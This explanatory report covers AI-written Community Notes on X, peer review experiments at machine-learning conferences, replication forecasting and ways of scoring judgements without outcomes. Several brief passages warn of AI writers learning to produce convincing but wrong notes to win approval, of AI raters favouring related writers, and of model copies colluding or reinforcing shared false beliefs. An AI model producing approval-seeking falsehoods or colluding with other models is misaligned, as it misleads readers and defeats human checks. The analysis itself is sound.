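Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes labelled helpful each day grew by 86.0% between the four weeks before the first AI writer joined and the four weeks to September 20, 2026. The comparison has no control group, so changes in events, users or X's rules could account for some of the growth. They also describe AI notes as adding to human notes. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had proposals only from AI writers, and 30% had them only from people. But on posts where notes from both the Community Writer and another writer remained, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, so some people who saw an AI note and moved on might otherwise have written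 their own.

The growth figure suggests that people wrote fewer helpful notes than a year earlier, when all the writers were human. If the Community Writer still had a 52% share in September, everyone else together produced 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 times as many helpful notes as a year earlier, so the number written by people would have fallen by at least 11%. This estimate is rough because it combines June's share with September's growth, but it does not fit the idea that AI notes were added while the number of human notes stayed the same.

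### Collaborative notes

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes. An experienced note writer flags a post, and the AI model Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions written for 10,600 posts in the first three months.

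Only 1.8% of collaborative notes were displayed, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The 1.8% may count every version of a note separately, in which case about 345 versions were displayed. Even if each was on a different post, only about 3.3% of the posts would have gained a visible note.

The most likely reason is a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note received five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. X treats each new version as a new note, so the old ratings do not carry over, and only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. If twenty people rate a note with four versions, each version may get five ratings and none will reach ten. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward, using ratings from people who rated two versions to estimate how everyone else's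 opinion would have changed.

Other differences may also matter. People who rated collaborative notes had more polarised viewpoints than other raters, which makes agreement harder. About 5% of the suggestions objected to any use of AI in the programme. 77% of the posts had no other proposed note, perhaps because they were less visible or harder to check.

The human feedback seems to have helped. Final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts, and accepting a suggestion that challenged a factual claim was associated with a score increase of 0.085, a substantial step towards the threshold of 0.40. Scores would have risen somewhat without the feedback, because X is most likely to replace low-scoring drafts and a low score is partly bad luck. The final versions may still be better notes, but most never received enough ratings to be displayed.

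### Rater time as the limit

An AI writer can produce another note cheaply, but about ten people still have to read the post, consider the sources and rate the note. Li and colleagues had warned that AI writers could overload the raters. If each rating takes a minute and a half, as R Street assumes, contributors spent about 43,000 hours rating AI notes in seven months, including about 6,900 hours rating notes as not needed.

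Notes on less popular posts get too little attention from people on both sides. The total number of ratings is not obviously too small, since the notes in R Street's data received about 79 each on average, far more than the ten they needed. But ratings are concentrated on a few popular posts. De and colleagues found that human notes had an average of 76 raters but a median of only 23. Extra approval from people who already agree also does little for a note's score, as with note A.

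R Street proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. It found 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, applied each writer's past success rate and projected that X would display 6,193 more notes. This estimate is probably too high, although R Street calls it conservative. The success rate comes only from notes that received a verdict, and people may have ignored the others because the notes were unhelpful or the posts unimportant. X's software would also have blocked some of the notes because their ratings were one-sided.

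R Street also suggests letting AI systems rate notes, giving their ratings less weight than people's and using separate models to represent different political views. That would relieve the shortage but weaken the check that human raters provide. An AI rater trained on the same past ratings as an AI writer would tend to approve that writer's notes, including inaccurate ones. Li and colleagues would leave the decision to people and use AI to help them, for instance by having one system criticise a note while another defends it.

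### Concentration and participation

The extra coverage depends on very few writers. Human writing was also concentrated. Indicator found that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes in 2024. But 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote notes in a typical month that year, so 1% of even one month's authors is at least 300 people. Eight AI accounts now write a larger share of helpful notes, and they may have fewer than eight independent operators, because SpaceXAI runs the Community Writer through several accounts. If one model misreads a source or neglects a language, the same fault can affect thousands of notes.

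X has an interest in presenting this as a success. It sets the scoring rules and the quotas, runs the largest writer and employs the people who reported the results. But it publishes its code and data, so Indicator and R Street could count the notes themselves, and the Community Writer has to use the same public interface as its competitors.

R Street, an American think tank, has different interests. It uses the study to argue against European-style rules on content moderation and for a federal law that would override state regulation of AI. Part of its argument is that small operators, often individuals, run the most productive AI writers. Yet R Street also writes in the study that nobody outside X knows who operates the accounts, and by June the largest operator was SpaceXAI. R Street's counts of notes and ratings do not depend on its policy views.

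Human participation was already falling before AI writers arrived. Among people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The share of notes displayed also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

These two trends may be connected. Indicator's author and two colleagues compared people whose first notes scored just above 0.40 with those whose first notes scored just below it. The notes were probably about equally good, but only those above 0.40 were displayed, and their writers were 5% more likely to write again. The analysis had not been peer reviewed, and Indicator's author formerly directed a network of professional fact-checkers, a rival approach. If the finding is right, AI notes that compete for ratings could discourage people by leaving more human notes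 undisplayed. But the effect is small, and R Street found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026.

Losing raters would do more damage than losing writers, because under the current rules AI can write notes but not rate them. People have to rate notes before they can write them, so the two groups overlap, and someone who stops writing may well stop rating too.

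### Coordinated rating

Bridging protects against a crowd from one side, but less well against people who hide their side. Goyal and colleagues point out that regularisation pulls a new rater's viewpoint towards zero, so the software treats newcomers as neutral. Neutral raters strongly influence the helpfulness score because the viewpoint term can't explain their ratings.

Suppose three new accounts with a viewpoint of zero approve of note A from the earlier example. Refitting the model by least squares raises A's helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.66, ahead of B's. Three more supporters with known viewpoints on the larger side would have had no effect. X's full system has other defences, such as excluding raters with poor records from a later round of scoring, so a real attack would be harder.

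Goyal and colleagues propose multiplying each note's helpfulness by a number for each rater, which is higher the more their ratings tend to follow the estimated quality of notes. Raters with higher numbers have more influence. The researchers tested this model on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. For widely rated notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to be as accurate. When they added simulated attackers to the data, the scores of the targeted notes moved substantially less than under the standard one.

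The test on real ratings had no independent record of which notes were good, so it measured accuracy by how close a note's score came to the score it gets from a much larger set of ratings. The method therefore finds the consensus sooner, which would ease the shortage of raters, but it does not make the consensus more likely to be true. It could even give too little weight to a rater with specialist knowledge who regularly notices errors that both sides miss.

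### Approval and accuracy

Agreement between people who usually disagree is better evidence than agreement among allies because it rules out one common reason for approving of a bad note, though not others. If 90% of raters on each side believe a false note, its helpfulness in the simplified model is 0.9, the same as for a true note with the same ratings. Like a weighted average of forecasts, the formula can't correct a shared mistake.

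Raters have chosen well on at least one topic. A 2024 study by Allen and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, without years of training data on what raters like. Li and colleagues warned that AI writers trained on approval might learn to write notes that look neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Better models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for volunteers to spot in a minute or two.

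The favourable results for AI notes don't show whether the notes are accurate, because they all measure approval. R Street calls its share of helpful verdicts a measure of quality, and X counts notes with the helpful label. The Community Writer uses another AI model to compare its drafts with their sources, but that model may share the writer's mistakes. To find out how often displayed AI notes are wrong, independent experts would need to check a random sample without knowing who wrote each note or how people rated it.

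## Peer review and forecasts of replication

Peer review relies on very small groups. At a large machine-learning conference, three or four reviewers usually score each paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair recommends whether to accept it. No later event settles whether the decision was right, so organisers can't give reviewers Brier scores. But they can test whether a second group would reach the same decision. When a paper reports an experiment, other researchers can repeat it, which gives forecasters an outcome to predict.

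### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. The organisers describe the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the repeat.

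If the two committees each accepted 25% of papers at random, they would disagree on 37.5% of them. The chance that the first committee accepts a paper and the second rejects it is 0.25 × 0.75, or 18.75%, and the reverse is equally likely.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
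| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | about 49% | about 51% |

The committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have by chance. Even so, a different set of reviewers would have accepted different papers in place of about half of those chosen. The 2014 result surprised many researchers, although the median forecast on the forecasting site SciCast had been around 30% disagreement.

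The committees' disagreement rate fell from 25.9% in 2014 to 23.0% in 2021, but this doesn't show that reviewing improved. The 2021 figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the rest, which is 31% below the 38.7% expected by chance. The 2014 rate was also 31% below chance.

Many of the disputed papers were borderline. The 2021 organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. Area chairs said the paper could have gone either way in 48% of the answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and preferred the other committee's in 7%. Some disputes were more serious, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

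The two committees agreed least on which papers should get the conference's more prominent presentations. One chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random selection would have produced about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore warn that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices.

The way authors replied to reviews may have affected the comparison. They received both sets and were supposed to answer each independently, but for 50 papers they replied only to the committee that had given higher scores.

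### How much reviewers share

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to estimate how much of a score reflects the paper and how much reflects the reviewer. Their model is

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's leniency + reviewer's own view of the paper

The variances of the three terms were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After an adjustment for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

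This estimate may be too optimistic. It implies a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50 between two reviewers' adjusted scores. Cortes and Lawrence consider that consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But averages should agree more closely than individual scores do. If individual scores have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate groups of n reviewers have a correlation of

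nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.50 and three reviewers in each group, the expected correlation between the groups' average scores is 0.75. The observed correlation of 0.55 corresponds to an r of only about 0.29. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, and the model counted their agreement as a shared view of the paper. The 2021 results fit this explanation. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 at the end, so discussion barely increased agreement between committees.

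If r is 0.29, increasing the number of reviewers from three to six would raise the correlation between committees from 0.55 to about 0.71. It would also double the work, and more agreement wouldn't make the decisions right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They add that when errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may do less harm, because consistent errors could shut out the same kind of paper every time.

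### What later citations showed

About seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with each submission's citation count. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the results.

The correlation between scores and citations was indistinguishable from zero (0.05) among the 414 accepted papers. It was 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, so scores explained about 5% of the variation in those papers' citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

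The results for accepted papers are weaker evidence than they look. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) notes that the low correlation between scores and citations probably reflects a restricted range. Acceptance depended largely on scores, so the accepted papers had fairly similar scores, which would hide much of any relationship with citations. The sample of rejected papers is also incomplete, because nearly half could not be traced.

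Still, some rejections look like mistakes when judged by citations. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. But citations measure attention, and researchers may cite a paper because it is clearly written or because they want to refute it. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than the quality scores they gave, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clear papers, which other researchers find easier to use.

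### AI feedback to reviewers

Reviewers began using language models before conferences provided them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024, another large machine-learning conference, used them to help write reviews. By early 2026, Nature had reported in a headline that more than half of researchers were using AI for peer review, often against guidance, according to the reference list in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). The two figures cover different groups, and "using AI" can mean anything from correcting grammar to generating the whole review.

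Thakkar and colleagues tested a more limited use at ICLR 2025. They randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive private feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system flagged unprofessional remarks and vague criticisms for reviewers to make specific, and pointed to passages that might answer their questions. It did not suggest new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore it. Each review took about a minute to process and cost around 50 cents.

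Of the reviewers who received the feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Selection for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average, and authors' replies were 6% longer. Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. These cases all came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to favour longer reviews, which may explain some of the preference.

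There is no evidence that the feedback made reviewers' judgements more accurate. Average score changes did not differ significantly between the two groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers that had at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the number of papers, is about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Even a clear increase would not show whether the additional acceptances were deserved. The system's designers required it to be certain and to quote the paper, so it rarely commented on reviewers' misunderstandings and most of its advice concerned vague wording.

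An experiment could test whether AI feedback makes reviewers more accurate. Researchers would plant errors in some papers, then give the same set of papers to two groups of reviewers, only one of which receives AI feedback. If the feedback helps, that group should find more of the errors without raising more false alarms.

### AI reviews at AAAI-26

The AAAI-26 conference added a clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in its full review process. The AI did not replace any human reviewers or give scores. Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, report that it produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits.

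The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses, each about a particular review. They rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest difference was 0.67, for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and overemphasized minor issues.

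Participation was voluntary, and the mix of respondents may exaggerate the AI's advantage. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and authors may judge criticism of their own work more harshly. Biswas and colleagues found that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and area chairs did.

AI reviews seem to be more consistent than human ones. Authors' ratings of how thorough the reviews were varied less for AI reviews, and some respondents praised these as a safeguard against a careless or biased reviewer. But if one system reviews every paper, the same blind spot can affect thousands of decisions. Cortes and Lawrence worried about this kind of consistent error.

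So far, the effect on reviewers' opinions appears modest. Only 13.8% of responses from reviewers and area chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. About half agreed that the AI had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The pilot had no comparison group without AI reviews, so it can't show whether they led the conference to accept better papers.

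Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors, so they knew what each review should find. A language model inserted 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, and another model judged whether each review had found the error.

| Type of planted error | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Argument | 35% | 67% |
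| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The separate stages helped. The stage that checked significance found 53% of the errors of that type, so the final review left out some problems that the system had already found. The test had no human baseline and did not measure false alarms. Errors written by a language model may also be easier for another model to find than researchers' own mistakes.

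### Forecasting whether a study will replicate

A study replicates if researchers test the same question with new data and get a similar result. In a replication survey, researchers read the original paper and estimate the probability that it will replicate, and the organisers combine their estimates. A replication market is a prediction market on whether the study will replicate. Either method costs much less than repeating the study, so forecasts can help researchers decide which studies to repeat.

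Early results were encouraging, though based on small samples. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects in *Predicting replicability* and found that markets had correctly predicted 73% of 103 outcomes (95% interval roughly 64% to 81%).

DARPA, a US defence research agency, began a much larger programme called SCORE in 2019. The agency wanted software that could rate the reliability of social and behavioural research at least as well as the best expert methods, according to Social Science Space (2019). The programme sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018.

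SCORE published its main results in April 2026. Researchers had repeated studies from 164 papers, and 49.3% replicated by the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that forecasts from the repliCATS project, which used structured group discussion, were right 76% of the time, and those from Replication Markets 78%. A forecaster who gave the same answer for every study would have been right only about half the time. Both accuracy figures use each method's best-performing measure, so they may somewhat overstate how well the methods did.

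None of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective. Brian Nosek, one of the programme's leaders, told The New York Times (2026) that AI was detecting some signal but would need to be far more accurate to use on its own. The programme began before today's language models existed, so this result may be weak evidence of what current models could do.

The replicated papers were not a random sample either. Researchers completed replications for 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, and their choices depended on cost, access and expertise. Forecasters may be less accurate about studies that are harder to repeat.

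### A market of people and algorithms

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, published in May 2026, tested whether people and algorithms forecast replication better together. Its markets ran three years earlier, in April 2023, and its algorithms were trading agents rather than language models. The agents were trained on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal. An agent bought contracts when a new paper resembled the one it represented and the price was acceptable. During training, profitable agents survived and produced slightly altered copies of themselves.

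The researchers chose 30 claims from SCORE, five in each of six fields, whose replication results were not yet public. Each of the 97 human participants had a doctorate, was studying for one or was university faculty. They received the papers two days in advance and had $25 to trade on each claim over 12 hours. Each agent had $500. An automated market maker set prices using Hanson's logarithmic rule. People could keep their final balance from one randomly chosen market out of every five, so they had a reason to take every market seriously.

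All 30 claims had an agent-only market and a hybrid market of people and agents. Only the 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology also had a human-only market, so they allow the fairest comparison. The table pools the study's reported closing prices for those 15 claims.

| Market | Average gap between price and outcome | Brier score | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 0.484 | 0.262 | 8 of 15 |
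| People and agents | 0.453 | 0.258 | 7 of 15 |
| People only | 0.443 | 0.244 | 9 of 15 |

People alone had the lowest error overall, so these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that hybrid markets consistently matched or outperformed both alternatives. People did far better in psychology, with an average gap of 0.378 against 0.523 for the hybrid market. The hybrid market did best in sociology and was almost level with people in economics. None of the three did much better than always answering 50% (0.25), and 15 claims are too few to rank them.

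The human-only result may even understate people's accuracy. For one sociology claim that replicated, the paper lists a human-only price of 23 cents but records the market as predicting replication. If 23 cents was the price of the opposite contract, the average gap for people falls from 0.443 to 0.407 and they made ten correct predictions.

Agents priced all 30 claims above 50 cents, so they predicted that every claim would replicate, and 17 did. Adding people lowered the average gap over all 30 claims slightly, from 0.470 to 0.454, but the hybrid markets made only 16 correct predictions. They did better than the agents in four fields and worse in marketing and education.

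One psychology claim that did not replicate shows how the agents could dilute good human judgement. People alone priced it at 17 cents, agents alone at 71 cents and the hybrid market at 57 cents. The agents' much larger budgets may have made it hard for people to correct them, and some participants did not trade. The experiment did not vary the agents' budgets, so it can't show whether smaller ones would have helped.

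### What research review can score

Even a forecast about replication needs a precise resolution rule. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the SCORE replication paper, applied 13 definitions of success and found replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A forecaster who expects a real but much smaller effect could be right under one definition and wrong under another. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.10 in the replications and 0.25 in the original studies.

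Reviewers can also predict whether someone else will get the same answer from the original data. SCORE researchers tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately for 74% and precisely for 54%. The main obstacle was access to data, which were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. In a separate test of 100 papers, independent analysts chose their own reasonable ways to analyse the original data, and 74% of their analyses reached the original conclusion.

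The Center for Open Science reports that success on one of these tests was only weakly related to success on another, so a platform would have to score forecasts of each one separately. For example, a result that is easy to recalculate from the original data can still fail to replicate with new participants.

Importance has no comparable test. In 2014, NeurIPS asked reviewers whether each paper might have a major impact. The answers from two committees reviewing the same papers correlated at only 0.27, and among accepted papers, the answers correlated at 0.16 with later citations. Reviewers can partly check originality by looking for an earlier paper with the same result, but if the earlier work is only similar, they have to decide how much the difference matters.

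Cortes and Lawrence recommend that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that organisers combine the scores using weights agreed in advance. Organisers could then compare the rigour scores with errors found later, without treating a reviewer's unusual opinion about a paper's importance as a mistake.

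## Questions whose answers come late or never

A Brier score compares a probability with an outcome, so it can't be calculated until the outcome is known. For some questions that takes decades. Nobody can yet check an estimate of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, for example. Other questions, such as whether a work of art has merit, never get an answer that everyone accepts. When a question is about the effects of a choice, we can observe only what follows from the option chosen. If a government does not require face masks, nobody can observe how many people would have died if it had.

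Without scores, a platform can't identify its best forecasters, correct their biases or reward their effort. It could score short-term indicators instead, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes good indicators of long-run outcomes as hard to find. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score a judgement against other people's judgements. These methods all depend on assumptions about what those people know.

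### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying skilled forecasters to predict each other's forecasts. The organiser recruits people with strong records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. Everyone forecasts the same quantity, and the organiser pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question well, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

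People can also agree on an answer without doing the work to find a good one. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on a number, even zero, nobody gains by changing it alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one member of the group always does the serious modelling, 500 million is the only number that can win. This argument depends on everyone who does the modelling reaching the same answer.

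Forecasters may also leave out evidence that they think the other team lacks, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. The person who finds it must still persuade teammates, because one informed member hardly changes the team's median. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Organisers can make this harder by keeping team membership secret.

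Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned people to be scored by a Brier-type accuracy score, by reciprocal scoring or not at all, and analysed answers from 1,284 of them. The first two groups competed for accuracy prizes, while the third had a lottery. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

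| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scoring against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters, scored against the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring for the middle estimate. For the full range, it produced about two-thirds as much improvement as ordinary scoring, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, not of people like themselves, so the test covers the case where the reference group is better at forecasting than the people being scored.

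A second study used the method for questions that would never resolve. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies, including two bundles. The teams ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83), though some of this agreement was almost automatic because a bundle should rank above its parts. They expected the most benefit from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020.

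The forecasts of deaths without new policies could be checked, and they were much too low. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, but there had been nearly 317,000 deaths that year by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring can't penalise this kind of error, because if both teams are too optimistic by the same amount, their members earn as much as if they had all been right. The ranking of policies could still be sound, but later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that those studies mostly covered looser orders.

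In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, usually by a small amount.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring needs people with track records. The economist Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which dates from 2004, needs only a large group. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of the group will choose each one. They receive points for an accurate prediction, plus points for their answer:

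answer score = ln(actual share choosing the answer ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 60% of a group answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but members predicted on average that 75% would. Those who answered "yes" score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Those who answered "no" score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47.

The formula encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. People who like a film, for example, tend to give higher estimates of how many others like it than people who dislike it do. Each person therefore expects their true opinion to be more common than the average prediction, so answering truthfully gives the best expected score. This works only if respondents start from the same background beliefs and update them correctly, and if the group is large enough that one person barely affects the totals.

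*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a test in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. The scores heavily penalised claims to recognise the made-up items, and paying people according to their scores made their answers more truthful.

Honest people can still be wrong, though. A respondent who believes that Philadelphia is the capital will honestly give that answer. The truth serum is therefore most useful for opinions and private behaviour, where the researcher only wants an honest answer.

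### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two reports to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" gets 60% of the votes against a predicted 75%, while "no" gets 40% against a predicted 25%. The rule therefore selects "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

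Comparing two possible worlds shows why. In the real one, 60% of people say "yes" because they know that Philadelphia is a large historic city. In a world where it was the capital, 90% would say "yes". People know roughly how the vote would split in each world but not which world they are in, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is at one end of that range. If it is below the average prediction, Philadelphia is not the capital, and "no" is right even though it lost the vote.

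Asking people how confident they are would not always give the same information. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which ideal respondents would give identical votes and confidence levels, although the right answers differ:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
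| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" share that "yes" voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" share that "no" voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

No formula that uses only the first three rows can get both questions right. The predictions distinguish the two questions, because 67% is below every prediction for Philadelphia and above every prediction for Columbia.

In tests on 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where respondents mostly predicted a fairly even split, which gave the rule little information to use. It helped with art prices because people assume that expensive works are rare. A professional shown a $100,000 artwork had about a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. In effect,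 the rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extended the rule to rankings. In an experiment with online workers, the extended rule outperformed standard voting methods even with only a little information about the workers' predictions.

The rule assumes that the group's members together have enough evidence to find the answer, and that an answer attracts more votes if it is right than if it is wrong. Some people know the state capitals, but perhaps nobody knows the outcome of an event decades away, in which case the rule can at most select the answer that best fits current evidence. Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions with known answers, so their results don't show how well it works for long-range forecasts.

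### When copies agree

A group of copies of one language model can break these assumptions. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 90% of runs whether or not "yes" is right. If the model can predict its own behaviour, each copy will predict that about 90% of the copies say "yes", so neither answer will be surprisingly popular except by chance. The vote contains no information about which answer is right, because it would split the same way in either case. Under reciprocal scoring, two teams of such copies would match each other closely and earn nearly the maximum score, whether or not they were right.

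Using different models helps only if some of them have information the others lack. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are often correlated, especially when the models come from the same developer. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* reports a test with four models on 871 code-review items. Every version of the truth serum, and the surprisingly popular rule, was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, a statistically significant difference. But the truth serum improved calibration, so the models' predictions about each other may help to show how far to trust an answer.

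Majority votes are not a safe alternative either. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that several ways of polling models brought no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer across five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some small models reach confident agreement on false claims when they talk to each other, and that how the models are connected has little effect on what they conclude. The paper suggests first testing pairs of models on claims known to be false, to see whether discussion moves them towards or away from believing those claims. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

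*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses related methods to evaluate and train language models without a stronger model as judge. Its theorems cover a single model that deceives while the others answer honestly, but not models that collude. Copies of a model with the same false belief pose a similar problem, since their answers can support each other even if none of them intends to deceive.

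### Conditional questions and causes

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as how many people will die if the government requires masks. The platform cancels the question if the condition is not met. Karger and colleagues warn against asking a second question about deaths without a mandate and treating the difference between the forecasts as the mandate's effect, because a severe epidemic both causes more deaths and makes a mandate more likely.

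Suppose that a severe wave and a mild wave are equally likely, and that a mandate cuts deaths by 10% in either case:

| | Deaths without a mandate | Deaths with a mandate | Chance of a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe wave | 400,000 | 360,000 | 80% |
| Mild wave | 200,000 | 180,000 | 20% |

If there is a mask mandate, the wave has an 80% chance of being severe, so the forecast is 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000 deaths. If there is no mandate, the chance is 20% and the forecast is 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000 deaths. Both forecasts are accurate, but an official who compared them would conclude that a mandate causes 84,000 extra deaths, when it prevents 30,000 on average.

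One remedy is to ask about more conditions. If the questions specify how severe the wave is, the comparison within each row of the table gives the right effect. Astral Codex Ten notes that ten yes-or-no conditions would create 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but feasible for an AI forecaster. At least one company already does something similar, although no study has measured how well it works. The remedy fails if the list omits an important condition.

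Karger and colleagues instead ask about a policy that starts immediately, with everything else held equal. Forecasters then don't need to consider why the government acted. But no such experiment takes place, so the organiser has to fall back on reciprocal scoring.

When an organisation uses conditional forecasts to make the decision, forecasters also have a reason to lie. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the better forecast and cancel the question about the other. It rewards forecasters for improving the Brier score of the published forecast. The published chances of success are 60% for product A and 70% for product B. A forecaster knows that B's figure is right but that A's true chance is only 30%.

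Correcting A to 30% earns nothing, because the company launches B and cancels the question about A. But if the forecaster also lowers B to 20%, and nobody corrects it in time, the company launches A, the worse product. The correction to A then earns an expected 0.09, the square of the gap between 60% and 30%, and the false forecast for B is not penalised because the company cancels that question.

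### Deciding some cases at random

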